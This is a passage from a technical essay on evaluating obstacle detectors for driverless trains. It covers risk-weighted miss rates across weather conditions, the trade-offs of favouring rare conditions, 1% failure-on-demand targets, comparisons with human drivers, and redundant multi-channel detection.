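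The tester can also measure what the vehicle does. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving systems based on vision-language models and reports how often they collide under corruption and how far their planned path is from a reference path. One method for adapting the model during operation produced paths slightly farther from the reference than the baseline did, but it had the lowest collision rate under every weather corruption. The collision rate measures the hazard more directly than any detection metric. However, it also depends on the planner and the simulated traffic, and it doesn't show on its own whether the detector or the planner needs to improve.

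### Which metric answers which question

A hazard analysis usually raises several of the questions below, so a developer will need several metrics. The examples are for the train.

| Question from the hazard analysis | Metric | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector find enough people in fog with a visibility of 400 metres? | Recall in that condition | Use the confidence threshold that the train will use |
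| Is there any condition in the ODD in which it performs dangerously badly? | Worst result over conditions | Leave out conditions outside the ODD, and test each one often enough |
| How likely is the system to miss a person on the track? | Probability of failure under random perturbations | Draw disturbances as they occur on demands, and count whole approaches |
| At what visibility does the train have to slow down? | Lowest intensity at which recall falls below the requirement | Check the steps in between |
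| Does the system report a person in time to brake? | Distance up to which detection is reliable | Allow no gaps at shorter distances |
| Could wrongly classified pixels hide an obstacle? | Share of wrong pixels in a moving window, within the danger zone | Vary the size of the window |
| How easily could an attacker change the output? | Smallest adversarial perturbation, or worst result within a fixed limit | A failed attack doesn't prove that none exists |
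| Does a disturbance cause missed people or unnecessary braking? | Misses and false alarms, counted separately | Compare with the truth, not with the output for the clean image |
| Does poor recall in fog come from the fog or from the detector in general? | rPC, next to clear-weather recall | Don't use it to rank detectors |
| Which of many detectors deserve a closer look? | mPC | Check the result for each corruption before rejecting or choosing one |

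## Weighting conditions by risk, and the danger of over-weighting rare ones

After testing, a detector has one miss rate for clear weather, another for rain and another for fog. To compare two detectors, the developer has to decide how much each of these rates should count. The harm to expect from misses provides a common scale. Per year, it is

$$H=D\sum_c p_c\,m_c\,h_c$$

$D$ is the number of demands per year, such as the times a person is on the track in front of a train. $p_c$ is the share of demands that occur in condition $c$, $m_c$ is the miss rate in that condition, and $h_c$ is the average harm per miss in that condition. For example, trains on a line might encounter 200 people a year, 4% of them in fog. If the detector misses 10% of the people in fog and 90% of those misses are fatal, fog accounts for 200 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.72 deaths a year.

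$D$ is the same for both detectors, so it affects whether either is good enough but not which is better. If a miss does equal harm in every condition, $h_c$ doesn't affect the ranking either. The detectors can then be ranked by their miss rate weighted by demands, which equals the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if the tester counts whole approaches.

However, the harm per miss can differ between conditions. A train hits a person at a lower speed if it has slowed down for fog, and at a higher speed if it is braking on wet leaves.

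Some published metrics include the harm but not the frequency. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues) multiplies each wrongly classified pixel by a weight before calculating intersection over union. The weight is higher in crowded places, for objects that the vehicle will soon reach, and for confusions that could lead to expensive accidents. In one example, the same overlap scores 0.46 for a distant person and 0.37 for a close one. But the weight is also higher where the network is unsure and where a type of object seldom appears in the training images, so rarity by itself makes an error count for more. This helps to find unusual images, which is the paper's aim, but it makes the score unsuitable as an estimate of risk.

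### Shares of demands and shares of operating hours

Weather records show how many operating hours a line spends in each condition. The formula needs shares of demands, which also depend on how often demands arise per hour in that condition. If $q_c$ is the share of hours and $r_c$ the number of demands per hour, then

$$p_c=\frac{q_c\,r_c}{\sum_k q_k\,r_k}$$

Suppose storms take up 1% of operating hours, and trees fall on the line 30 times as often per hour in a storm as at other times. Storms then account for 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99), or 23%, of the demands that involve trees. They may account for well below 1% of the demands that involve people on the track, because fewer people are outside in a storm. A developer with both use cases therefore needs two sets of weights, even if the train and the route are the same.

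False alarms need another set of weights. They mostly occur while the track is clear, so their number depends on the hours the train spends in each condition. A detector that often reports phantom obstacles in drizzle will stop many trains if it drizzles a lot, regardless of how many people are on the track.

The shares also change with the design of the system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that exposure to a situation can depend heavily on the vehicle's own decisions. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.) For example, a train that is not run automatically in fog has no demands in fog. The paper splits a tolerable rate of harm along a chain from triggering conditions, such as fog, through hazardous behaviour and hazardous events to harm. Similarly, a developer can start with a tolerable $H$ in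 the formula above and work back to the miss rates that would achieve it.

How often a condition appears in a dataset is a poor guide to how often a system will encounter it in operation or how much of the risk it accounts for. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) mentions an earlier classification of unusual driving situations that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but it also cites automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler that operate only in traffic jams.

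### A framework with room for weights

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, developed a general version of this calculation at the testing company Neurocat and Volkswagen. They start from statistical decision theory, which defines the risk of a decision rule as its expected loss, and include disturbances of the input:

$$\rho=\int_X\int_N L\big(f(x+\delta)\big)\,dP_x(\delta)\,dP(x)$$

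Here $x$ is an image, $\delta$ a disturbance, $f$ the model and $L$ the damage its output would cause. The inner integral averages the damage over all disturbances that can affect the image, weighting each by its probability. The outer integral averages the result over all images.

Schwerdtner and colleagues contrast this with two common measures of robustness. The first is the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer, which ignores how damaging and how likely each perturbation is. The second, "adversarial risk", takes the most damaging permitted perturbation of each image, which makes sense if an attacker chooses the perturbation but not if the weather causes it. They reason that a very damaging perturbation that hardly ever occurs needs less action than a milder one that occurs regularly.

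To estimate the risk, the tester draws images and disturbances at random, runs the model on them and stores every loss in a large table. The average over one part of the table, such as city images with rain, is a key risk indicator (KRI). The total risk is a weighted sum of the KRIs:

$$\hat\rho=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If the weights $\alpha_i$ are shares of demands and the loss is the harm from a miss, multiplying $\hat\rho$ by the number of demands gives the expected harm $H$. Storing the results separately for each condition lets the tester see which condition causes most of the risk and change the weights later without running the model again.

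Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 image classifiers for CIFAR-10. All were residual networks with 72 or 114 layers, but their training differed. Some learned from images with added noise or other alterations, some from adversarial examples, and some with a different training loss. The tests covered four groups of disturbances:

- changes to the sensor image (brightness, contrast, shadows and rotation)
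- random noise of three kinds
- rain and fog
- attacks by three algorithms.

The loss was 1 if the predicted class changed and 0 if it didn't. Adding noise or altered images to the training data improved robustness to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts. A training loss called guided complement entropy made the networks much more robust to attacks but hardly changed the other results. Separate KRIs showed this difference, whereas a single total would only have shown that the risk had fallen.

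However, for the final ranking, Schwerdtner and colleagues took the mean of all the KRIs. This gives attacks a quarter of the weight, whether one averages over the four groups or the twelve kinds of disturbance. Earlier in the paper, their example of a car's environment includes a 0.1% chance of an attack on a street sign. For that car, a weight of a quarter would be 250 times too high.

The paper says that a developer could weight the KRIs by probability, and it describes the study as preliminary. CIFAR-10 has no operating environment, so it offers no real probabilities to use. The network with "minimal risk" in the ranking is therefore only the one that coped best with an arbitrary mixture of disturbances. The loss is also a problem, because if a class change means a change from the answer for the clean image, as the name suggests, the ranking reflects stability rather than correctness.

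### Two detectors and four conditions

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A developer has tested two candidate detectors, A and B, in four conditions and has estimated how often people are on the track in each one.

| Condition | Share of demands | A misses | B misses | A: misses per 10,000 demands | B: misses per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 40 | 120 |
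| Rain | 15% | 2% | 4% | 30 | 60 |
| Fog | 4% | 10% | 8% | 40 | 32 |
| Snow on the lens | 1% | 40% | 15% | 40 | 15 |
| Plain average | | 13.1% | 7.1% | | |
| Weighted by demands | | 1.50% | 2.27% | 150 | 227 |

B would miss about 50% more people, even though it is almost twice as good by the plain average. Per 10,000 demands, it would miss 33 fewer people in fog and lens snow but 110 more in clear weather and rain. The plain average favours B because it gives snow on the lens 25 times its share of demands. B is also better by the worst result (15% against 40%) and by mean performance under corruption (mPC), which leaves out clear weather.

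The result depends on the estimated share of lens snow. If that share rises and the share of clear weather falls by the same amount, the weighted miss rates change as follows.

| Share of demands with snow on the lens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.30% | 2.20% |
| 1% | 1.50% | 2.27% |
| 2% | 1.90% | 2.41% |
| 4% | 2.69% | 2.68% |
| 6% | 3.48% | 2.95% |

B becomes the better choice when the share exceeds about 4%, or when the share stays at 1% but a miss with snow on the lens does more than about four times the harm of any other miss. Share and harm multiply, so doubling both makes the two detectors about equally good.

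Demands per hour affect the weighting in the same way. Suppose the table showed shares of operating hours instead, and the obstacles were fallen trees. With the same miss rates, B would be better if trees fell more than about four times as often per hour with snow on the lens as without it, which is plausible because wet snow breaks branches. A could then be the better detector for people and B for trees.

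### The argument against over-weighting

The example involves a choice between two finished detectors. A more far-reaching worry is that unsuitable metrics also make new detectors less safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. Common robustness metrics weight all conditions equally or take the worst one.
2. In operation, some conditions are far more frequent than others.
3. Engineers optimise what the metrics measure.
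4. Gains in rare conditions cost performance in common ones.

If all four premises are true, engineers who follow the metrics will tend to build detectors that do better in the rare conditions but miss more people overall.

Much published research uses metrics that give rare conditions more weight than their frequency would. For example, *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) reports a mean score over dense fog, light fog and clear weather, so fog has two thirds of the weight. Changing from an average to a worst-case metric doesn't necessarily help, because both may favour the same model. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), models with a better equal-weight average over groups of data also tended to have a better result in the worst group. Recall on images that a train has recorded at random doesn't over-weight rare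 conditions, because common conditions dominate such a collection.

Difficult conditions aren't always rare. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes. Their scores for cars were between 0.77 and 0.84 in fog and snow but between 0.56 and 0.65 at night. Trains run at night throughout the year, so frequency alone would justify a large weight for darkness.

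Some researchers do optimise the robustness metric they measure. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) describes it as common practice in one branch of research to choose the model with the best accuracy in its worst group. Manufacturers may not choose models this way, especially if they also measure misses in clear weather and would notice an increase.

### Does robustness in fog cost performance in clear weather?

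If a model has the lowest average loss that its network can reach on the training data, any other version of the network that does better on a rare group must do at least slightly worse elsewhere. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), minimising the average loss gave the worst results for a minority group, while minimising the worst-case loss helped that group but worsened average performance. The paper proposes methods that fall between these two extremes.

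This reasoning applies only to a detector that is already as good as its design and training data allow. A better camera or more training images can reduce misses both in fog and in clear weather. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether giving fog more weight increases misses in clear weather in practice, and by how much.

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran a fairly clean comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They trained the same network to detect drones from the ground, once on clear images and once on an equal mixture of clear and artificially foggy images. They repeated each training three times and tested both versions at ten fog densities. The scores are mean average precision (mAP).

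| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest fog | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Moderate fog (fifth of ten levels) | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Heaviest fog | 0.022 | 0.093 |

In clear weather the score fell by about 9%. The differences between repeated trainings were much smaller, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper cites an earlier experiment with lidar and cameras in which similar training reduced performance in clear weather by about 8%.

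Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that the loss from fog training is small compared with the gain, which is true if a foggy image matters as much as a clear one. Averaged over the ten densities, the gain is 0.22 and the loss is 0.052, so by this score fog training is a net benefit only if fog makes up more than about 19% of demands.

Recall, which is closer to risk, gives a lower threshold. Fog training reduced recall in clear weather from 91.9% to 89.6%. The version without fog training found only 38.2% of drones at the third-lightest fog level. Even if the fog-trained version found the same share of drones in that fog as in clear weather, the training would reduce total misses only if such fog made up more than 4% of demands. On a line with as much fog as in the invented example, the training would at best make no difference.

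The downside might be smaller if fewer of the training images were foggy. Half of them were, which is far more fog than almost any line gets, and Levy Birkental and colleagues didn't try other mixtures. Their artificial fog is also crude, because it is always thickest in the middle of the image, regardless of distance.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) used more realistic fog and road images. It trained one version of its detector only on clear images and another only on foggy ones, with visibilities between 50 and 300 metres. The fog-trained version scored lower in clear weather (0.308 against 0.335) and higher in simulated fog with a visibility of 150 metres (0.319 against 0.264). It would be the better choice if such fog made up more than about a third of demands. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images would probably have reduced the clear-weather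 score by less.

On 1,140 photographs of real fog, however, the fog-trained version did slightly worse (0.059 against 0.065). Because it had also lost accuracy in clear weather, no weighting of the two conditions can justify choosing it. Further training on real foggy images had a much larger effect. A detector trained on them without any simulated fog reached 0.255 on the real images set aside for testing.

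Some evidence, however, suggests that a model can improve on rare or difficult cases without losing much accuracy elsewhere. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* reports that adding simulated fog to the training data doesn't hurt lidar detection in clear weather "too much". *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) presents a new training method that had both the best average accuracy (0.715) and the best worst-group accuracy (0.613) of the methods compared on Adult, a standard collection of census records. The other methods had evidently not reached the point where improving average or worst-group accuracy requires lowering the other.

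The premise is therefore a reasonable default when developers shift a single network's training towards fog, but it does not always hold. The loss in clear weather was a few points in the camera experiments, and even a small loss there can outweigh a large gain in a condition that accounts for 1% of demands. Developers can check for such a loss by comparing clear-weather recall before and after each change.

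### When rare conditions deserve the weight

A rare condition can warrant a large weight because its consequences are catastrophic. Missing a landslide after heavy rain could derail a full train. If such a miss kills 50 times as many people as missing a person on the track, it should count 50 times as much. Expected harm already includes this through $h_c$, so the objection applies only to weighting by frequency alone.

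Some people would go further and say that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects this view by averaging the harm over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of demands. Engineers use it to design controllers, and *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) applies the idea of designing for risk to perception. If every miss does the same harm, CVaR doesn't help in choosing between A and B. Both detectors miss more than 1% of people, so the worst 1% of demands are all misses for either one. CVaR becomes useful once the developer has estimated how much the harm varies.

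The probabilities are a more serious difficulty. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that estimating how often triggering conditions occur requires new kinds of statistics, and that existing crash data, weather records and maintenance reports were not made for this purpose. Suppose the 1% estimate for lens snow comes from 100 recorded cases of people on the track, one of them with snow on the lens. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes the point at which B becomes better. More weather data would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertain part is how often people are on the track in such weather.

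According to the same study, conditions also depend on one another, so the developer needs shares for combinations of them too. Vassilev and colleagues simulated one approach to a stop sign in extreme weather, with a tree partly hiding the sign. The networks' confidence rose and fell erratically, and the system never met the criterion for a safe approach.

Many rare conditions can also add up to a common one. Schmidt and colleagues describe the variety of possible road scenarios as endless. If detector A misses 40% of people in each of 50 conditions, and each condition accounts for 0.2% of demands, then each adds only 0.08 percentage points to the weighted miss rate, and a developer could dismiss it as negligible. Together, the 50 conditions account for 10% of demands and would raise A's miss rate from 1.5% to about 5.4%. The developer should give such conditions a joint weight and test a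 random selection of them.

Giving weight to known rare cases may also help with unknown ones. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes an experiment that left a minority group out of the training data entirely. Tuning the model on a different, intermediate group still gave good results for the missing one, with little loss in average performance. This is unlikely to hold for every unlisted disturbance, since training against fog probably won't help with a cracked windscreen.

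Finally, how risk is distributed matters as well as total harm. Workers who clear snow from the points are on the track in the conditions in which A misses 40% of people. They make up a small share of demands, so they have little effect on the weighted average, but they face a much higher risk than anyone else. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning* reports an extreme form of this pattern, in which models trained for average accuracy had moderate averages but accuracies close to zero for some minority groups. One can accept that A would kill fewer people and still think it wrong to expose these workers to that risk without further protection.

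### Ranges of weights

When the shares are uncertain, the developer can calculate the result for every plausible value. If A is better throughout the range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. With the interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for lens snow, A is better at one end and B at the other. A would be at most about 0.4 percentage points worse than B, while B could be about 1.0 points worse than A. This favours A unless misses with snow on the lens do more harm than others.

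Such a range has to come from data or documented judgement. If it runs from 0% to 100%, the comparison becomes a worst-case metric again.

*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* criticises the usual worst-group criterion for choosing models because it discards information from all other groups and relies on the worst group in validation resembling the worst one in use. The paper proposes a compromise in which several poorly performing groups count and the worst ones count most. This makes the result less dependent on a single noisy figure, but it weights conditions by difficulty and not by frequency, so B would still rank higher. The same is true of any scheme that gives a detector's worse conditions at least as much weight as its better ones.

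### A minimum for each condition

A developer could instead require the detector to miss no more than, say, 20% of people in any condition. This protects the workers in the snow, but it rules out A and leaves B, which misses 77 more people per 10,000 demands. A minimum requirement that ignores exposure can therefore lead to the same mistake as a worst-case metric. It is safer to use the requirement to reject unacceptable designs, then try to make A acceptable before settling for B.

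Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show how many false alarms can result from requiring a minimum detection rate in each type of weather. They leave the detector unchanged and adjust only its confidence threshold. For each type of weather, they choose the highest threshold that keeps the share of missed objects on a set of calibration images within 20%, with a correction for the size of the set. On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, the separate thresholds missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects, while a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% in fog. The separate thresholds produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image.

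On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Many of these would be outside the vehicle's path, but a train processing ten images per second would still hardly move with so many false alarms.

Because of this, Taylor and colleagues propose to fix the price instead of the miss rate. The user states how many false alarms, $\lambda$, are acceptable to avoid one miss, and the system reports an object if the probability $p$ that it is real is at least

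$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If an object has probability $p$ of being real and a miss is as bad as $\lambda$ false alarms, reporting the object causes $1-p$ false alarms on average, and suppressing it does as much harm on average as $\lambda p$ false alarms. Reporting is therefore better when $p$ is above $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 99$, the system reports everything that has at least a 1% chance of being real. A single value of $\lambda$ treats a miss as equally bad in all weather, as the expected-harm formula does. A fixed limit on misses instead allows however many false alarms are needed to meet it in each condition. Taylor and colleagues have published a plan for evaluating the new rule, but no results yet.

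Adjusting the threshold only in fog leaves performance in clear weather unchanged, as does switching detectors only in fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) recommends a small set of models, such as one each for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog. In the invented example, using A in clear weather and rain and B in fog and lens snow would reduce the weighted miss rate to 1.17%, lower than with either detector alone. But the train has to recognise the condition correctly. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this with the camera alone and could not reliably identify fog, so a separate visibility sensor may be necessary.

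### Limits on operation

The operator can also take rare conditions out of the operational design domain (ODD). If automatic service stops in fog and when there is snow on the lens, only the demands in clear weather and rain remain. A then misses 0.7 of every 95 people, or 0.74%, and B misses 1.89%. Only A would meet a target of 1%, and it would do so without any improvement to the detector.

| Approach | Weighted miss rate | What it requires |
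|---|---|---|
| B in all conditions | 2.27% | Nothing further |
| A in all conditions | 1.50% | Accepting 40% misses with snow on the lens |
| A or B, depending on the condition | 1.17% | Recognising fog and lens snow |
| A, no service with snow on the lens | 1.11% | Recognising lens snow |
| A, no service in fog or with snow on the lens | 0.74% | Recognising both, and accepting more cancellations |

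The last figure assumes that the train always detects when it has to stop. If it fails to detect this in one case in ten, A's miss rate rises to 0.82%, which is still below the target.

Limiting operation may be the only remedy in dense fog. *FogDrive* (2026) recommends training on a mixture of fog densities, but finds that more data can't improve lidar performance in dense fog because few laser points return from beyond about 36 metres. The invented train, which brakes at 1 m/s², could stop within that distance only at about 30 km/h or less. Running at that speed may be better than suspending service, since passengers still get home and a collision is less likely to be fatal than at higher speed.

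Snow on the lens is different because the operator can prevent it. A heated window that halved the share of demands with snow on the lens would bring A to 1.30% across all conditions. The window costs less than retraining a network and, unlike training on a larger share of snowy images, doesn't make the detector worse in clear weather.

The formula also leaves out the risk to passengers who drive when their train is cancelled. They travel in the same fog, and driving is more dangerous than taking the train. This hardly matters if the limits apply for a few hours a year. On a foggy line where they apply for weeks, the operator should compare how much the limits reduce risk on the track with how much they increase it on the road.

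## Setting thresholds and the size of the test

Detector A had a weighted miss rate of 1.50% in the last example. Whether a train may use it depends on a safety requirement for the whole train, such as "as safe as a train with a driver". The developer has to turn this requirement into a limit on one metric, and then run a test large enough to show whether the detector meets that limit.

### Where the 1% comes from

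EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013 governs how railways assess the risk of a significant change, such as removing the driver. The applicant can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use (a reference system), or estimate the risk explicitly.

In safe.trAIn, the target is "overall as good as driver", which Zeller classifies as comparison with a reference system. The partners expressed this target as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) because a regional train very rarely meets a dangerous obstacle, less than once a year according to Meller and colleagues. Safety experts then derived a PFD of 1% using event trees, which follow a dangerous situation through its possible outcomes and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

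Meller and colleagues equate this with safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on a scale where SIL 4 is the strictest. They don't explain the conversion, but it agrees with IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which assigns SIL 2 to a PFD between 0.1% and 1% for functions with at most one demand a year. The target is therefore at the lenient end of SIL 2.

Estimating how many people a train endangers requires the number of demands as well as the PFD. With one demand a year, a PFD of 1% means one miss per train in 100 years, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) gives the limit for explicit risk estimation as 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents with one death. If every miss killed someone, a train with a PFD of 1% could have only one demand in 11 years. The target therefore relies on demands being that rare, or on some people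 hearing the horn and getting off the track.

It is also debatable whether the 1% comes from a comparison with the driver. Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit risk estimation, as an extension of the German study ATO-Risk, which had arrived at levels between SIL 1 and SIL 3 for selected functions. Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe that study in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (Oetting and Milius, 2023). They found no code of practice and no reference system for detecting people on open track, so they estimated the risk explicitly. They used a scoring table, because Germany lacks the data for a fully quantitative analysis, and used estimates of how often drivers make mistakes only to check the results.

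### How good is the driver?

Braband and colleagues use two methods to estimate how often a driver fails to react correctly to a clearly recognisable obstacle. The first gives 0.1% of cases and the second 0.3% to 0.9%. If it isn't immediately clear whether an object is a relevant obstacle, the second method gives error probabilities of up to 100%.

Accident records give a much worse picture. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) cites an analysis of accidents in an unnamed European region between 2022 and 2024. That analysis found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions.

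The first kind of figure measures whether the driver reacts to something in plain view, and the second measures whether the train avoids the collision. Even if the driver reacts perfectly, the train will hit someone who only becomes visible within the braking distance. Tagiew and Balaji list the distances at which drivers noticed objects in earlier German field experiments. The last column adds what would happen if the invented train, travelling at 100 km/h, began braking when the driver noticed the object.

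| Object | Median distance at detection | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | Stops in time |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 47 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 61 km/h |
| Person at night, with or without a safety jacket | Under 60 m | Over 92 km/h |

Whether a PFD of 1% is strict depends on what counts as a hit. If the system has to report a person in time for the train to stop, 1% is far better than any driver achieves at this speed. If it only has to react to people in plain view, 1% is slightly worse than the estimates for drivers. A developer who claims that the system matches the driver has to use the same definition for both.

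Direct measurements of drivers would help, and Tagiew and Balaji have published 711 from two simulator studies, one with 18 qualified drivers at TU Berlin and one with 25 at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). On straight track, cubes 90 or 180 centimetres wide appeared about 800 metres ahead, in strong or weak contrast to the surroundings. The simulated train ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h with different train protection systems. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube, but did not have to brake. The dataset records the reaction time, the distance to the cube and the time left before the train would reach it.

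The paper reports reaction times for 35 combinations of speed, apparent size, contrast and protection system, but draws no conclusions about how well drivers perform. It recommends comparing the combinations with tests that don't assume a normal distribution, because the logarithms of the reaction times may not follow one.

Neither the cleaned data nor the project report states how many cubes the drivers missed, which is the most important number for a PFD. Each combination also has only 15 to 25 measurements, and even 20 measurements without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of almost 14%.

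Other features limit what the reaction times can show:

- The same cube looked almost twice as large in the DLR simulator as in the Berlin one. A 90-centimetre cube filled as much of the driver's view as a real one would at about 460 metres, so one shouldn't pool the two studies.
- Drivers met up to eight cubes in about half an hour and knew that cubes would appear. Someone who meets an obstacle once a year is probably slower.
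- At 160 km/h, a train with the invented train's brakes needs 988 metres to stop, so even an instant reaction at 800 metres would be too late.

The data can support the narrower claim that a detector reports the cubes sooner than the drivers did. A developer could test this by showing the detector the same cubes.

Using the driver as a reference is also legally difficult, because the regulation requires a reference system to have similar functions and interfaces and to work in similar operating and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that colour cameras are similar enough to human eyes. A train that also relies on laser scanners has a different interface, so its developer has to reach at least the same level of safety through another reference system or one of the other two principles.

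### When one minus recall equals the PFD

The equation used in safe.trAIn holds only if the tester counts whole approaches rather than frames. Suppose testers record 100 approaches to a person, each with 77 frames between 600 metres and the braking point at 386 metres. Two detectors each miss 77 of the 7,700 frames, so both have a recall of 99% over frames. The first detector's misses are scattered over many approaches and it still reports everyone in time, so its PFD in this test is 0%. The second misses every frame of one approach, so its PFD is 1%.

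Tagiew makes a similar objection to mean average precision, which scores single images rather than the sequence a train records as it approaches an obstacle. He proposes plotting the distance at which a detector has found a chosen percentage of obstacles against false alarms per hour. A detector that has found 99% of obstacles by the time the train is at the braking distance from them meets the 1% target, and the plot shows how many false alarms it raises per hour.

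False alarms need their own threshold, which must be far stricter per frame. At ten frames per second, a train processes 36,000 frames an hour. If each false alarm stops the train, a limit of one unnecessary stop in 1,000 hours allows one false alarm in 36 million frames.

The equation also assumes that the tested demands resemble those in service. Running the same number of approaches in each condition would give detector A a PFD of 13.1% instead of 1.50%.

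The mix of people in the test also matters. Braband and colleagues exclude trespassers and suicides from the calculated target because German law already forbids them to enter the track, but still want the system to detect them as well as possible. Their explicit analysis covers children, people with disabilities, people who have slipped down an embankment, and workers. Whom the target covers affects the test, even though a detector can't distinguish a trespasser from a lost walker. If most test subjects are upright adults, recall may be high even if the detector often misses small children or someone lying injured between the rails.

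Nobody has yet settled which scenarios such a test should contain. DLR's *ATO application scenarios* describes a project that is developing a method for choosing them and is due to run until April 2027. The description does not commit the project to producing finished test cases.

### Dividing the target among components

The 1% applies to the whole function, so each component gets only a share of it. Suppose the invented train has a camera and a laser scanner, and brakes if either reports a person. The developer reserves 0.3 percentage points for other failures, such as placing the person on the wrong track, which leaves 0.7 points for both sensors missing the person. If the scanner misses 10% of people and the two sensors fail independently, the camera can miss up to 7%, because 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007. The threshold for the camera's recall is therefore 93%.

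If the camera's and scanner's misses are not independent, this threshold could be much too low. In the worst case, the scanner also misses everyone the camera misses. The train would then miss 7% of people, and the camera would need a recall of 99.3% to meet the target.

### A freight train with six channels

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) relies much more heavily on independence. GoA 4 is the highest grade of automation, with no staff on board. The paper considers freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h and detect obstacles only with cameras. The hazard is that the system fails to report an obstacle, and the paper sets the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3.

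The basic module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter compares the results and reports an obstacle if either channel does.

The first step is a fault tree, which starts from the hazard and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The hazard could occur if the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly, or if both channels fail at once. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that conventional software and hardware developed to SIL 4 contain no remaining design faults, so the main concern is that both channels overlook the same obstacle.

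In the second step, testers look for kinds of obstacle that the network can't recognise. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes that it treats as equivalent. They then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. The mathematics is that of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets one must buy to complete a set of picture cards. For classes with probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_\ell$, the expected number of draws is

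$$E(X)=\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1-e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

With 100 equally common classes, this is about 519 images. The testers then suppose there is one more class, which the network always misses, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly reveal it. If that many draws reveal no such class, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this method to counting misses, which takes too many images when the error probability is small. But the hidden class creates the same problem for this method. If the class makes up 1% of obstacles, the chance of not drawing it in $n$ images is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% only after 299 images. If it makes up 0.1%, the testers need 2,995. The method checks that the test covers everything the network distinguishes, but it doesn't reduce the number of images needed to rule out a rare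 blind spot.

The third step tests whether the two channels are independent. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure.

This is the weakest step. Two good detectors detecting the same person should both rely on pixels that show the person, so the test may find a relation between channels that rarely fail together. Conversely, one channel may rely on pixels showing the head and the other on pixels showing the legs, yet both may fail in the dark. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct.

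In the fourth step, a model of the module's states gives the probability that it overlooks an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues cite reports that neither kind of channel currently has an error probability below 2%, and use 4% for each in their example. The module then fails in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases. They assume two demands a day, counting both obstacles and degraded images, which gives a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. They report 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from their figures. Both rates are hundreds of times too high.

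The last step therefore combines three such modules, with different training and different software. The train brakes unless all three report a clear track:

$$\frac{2}{24}\times 0.0016^3\approx 3.4\times10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

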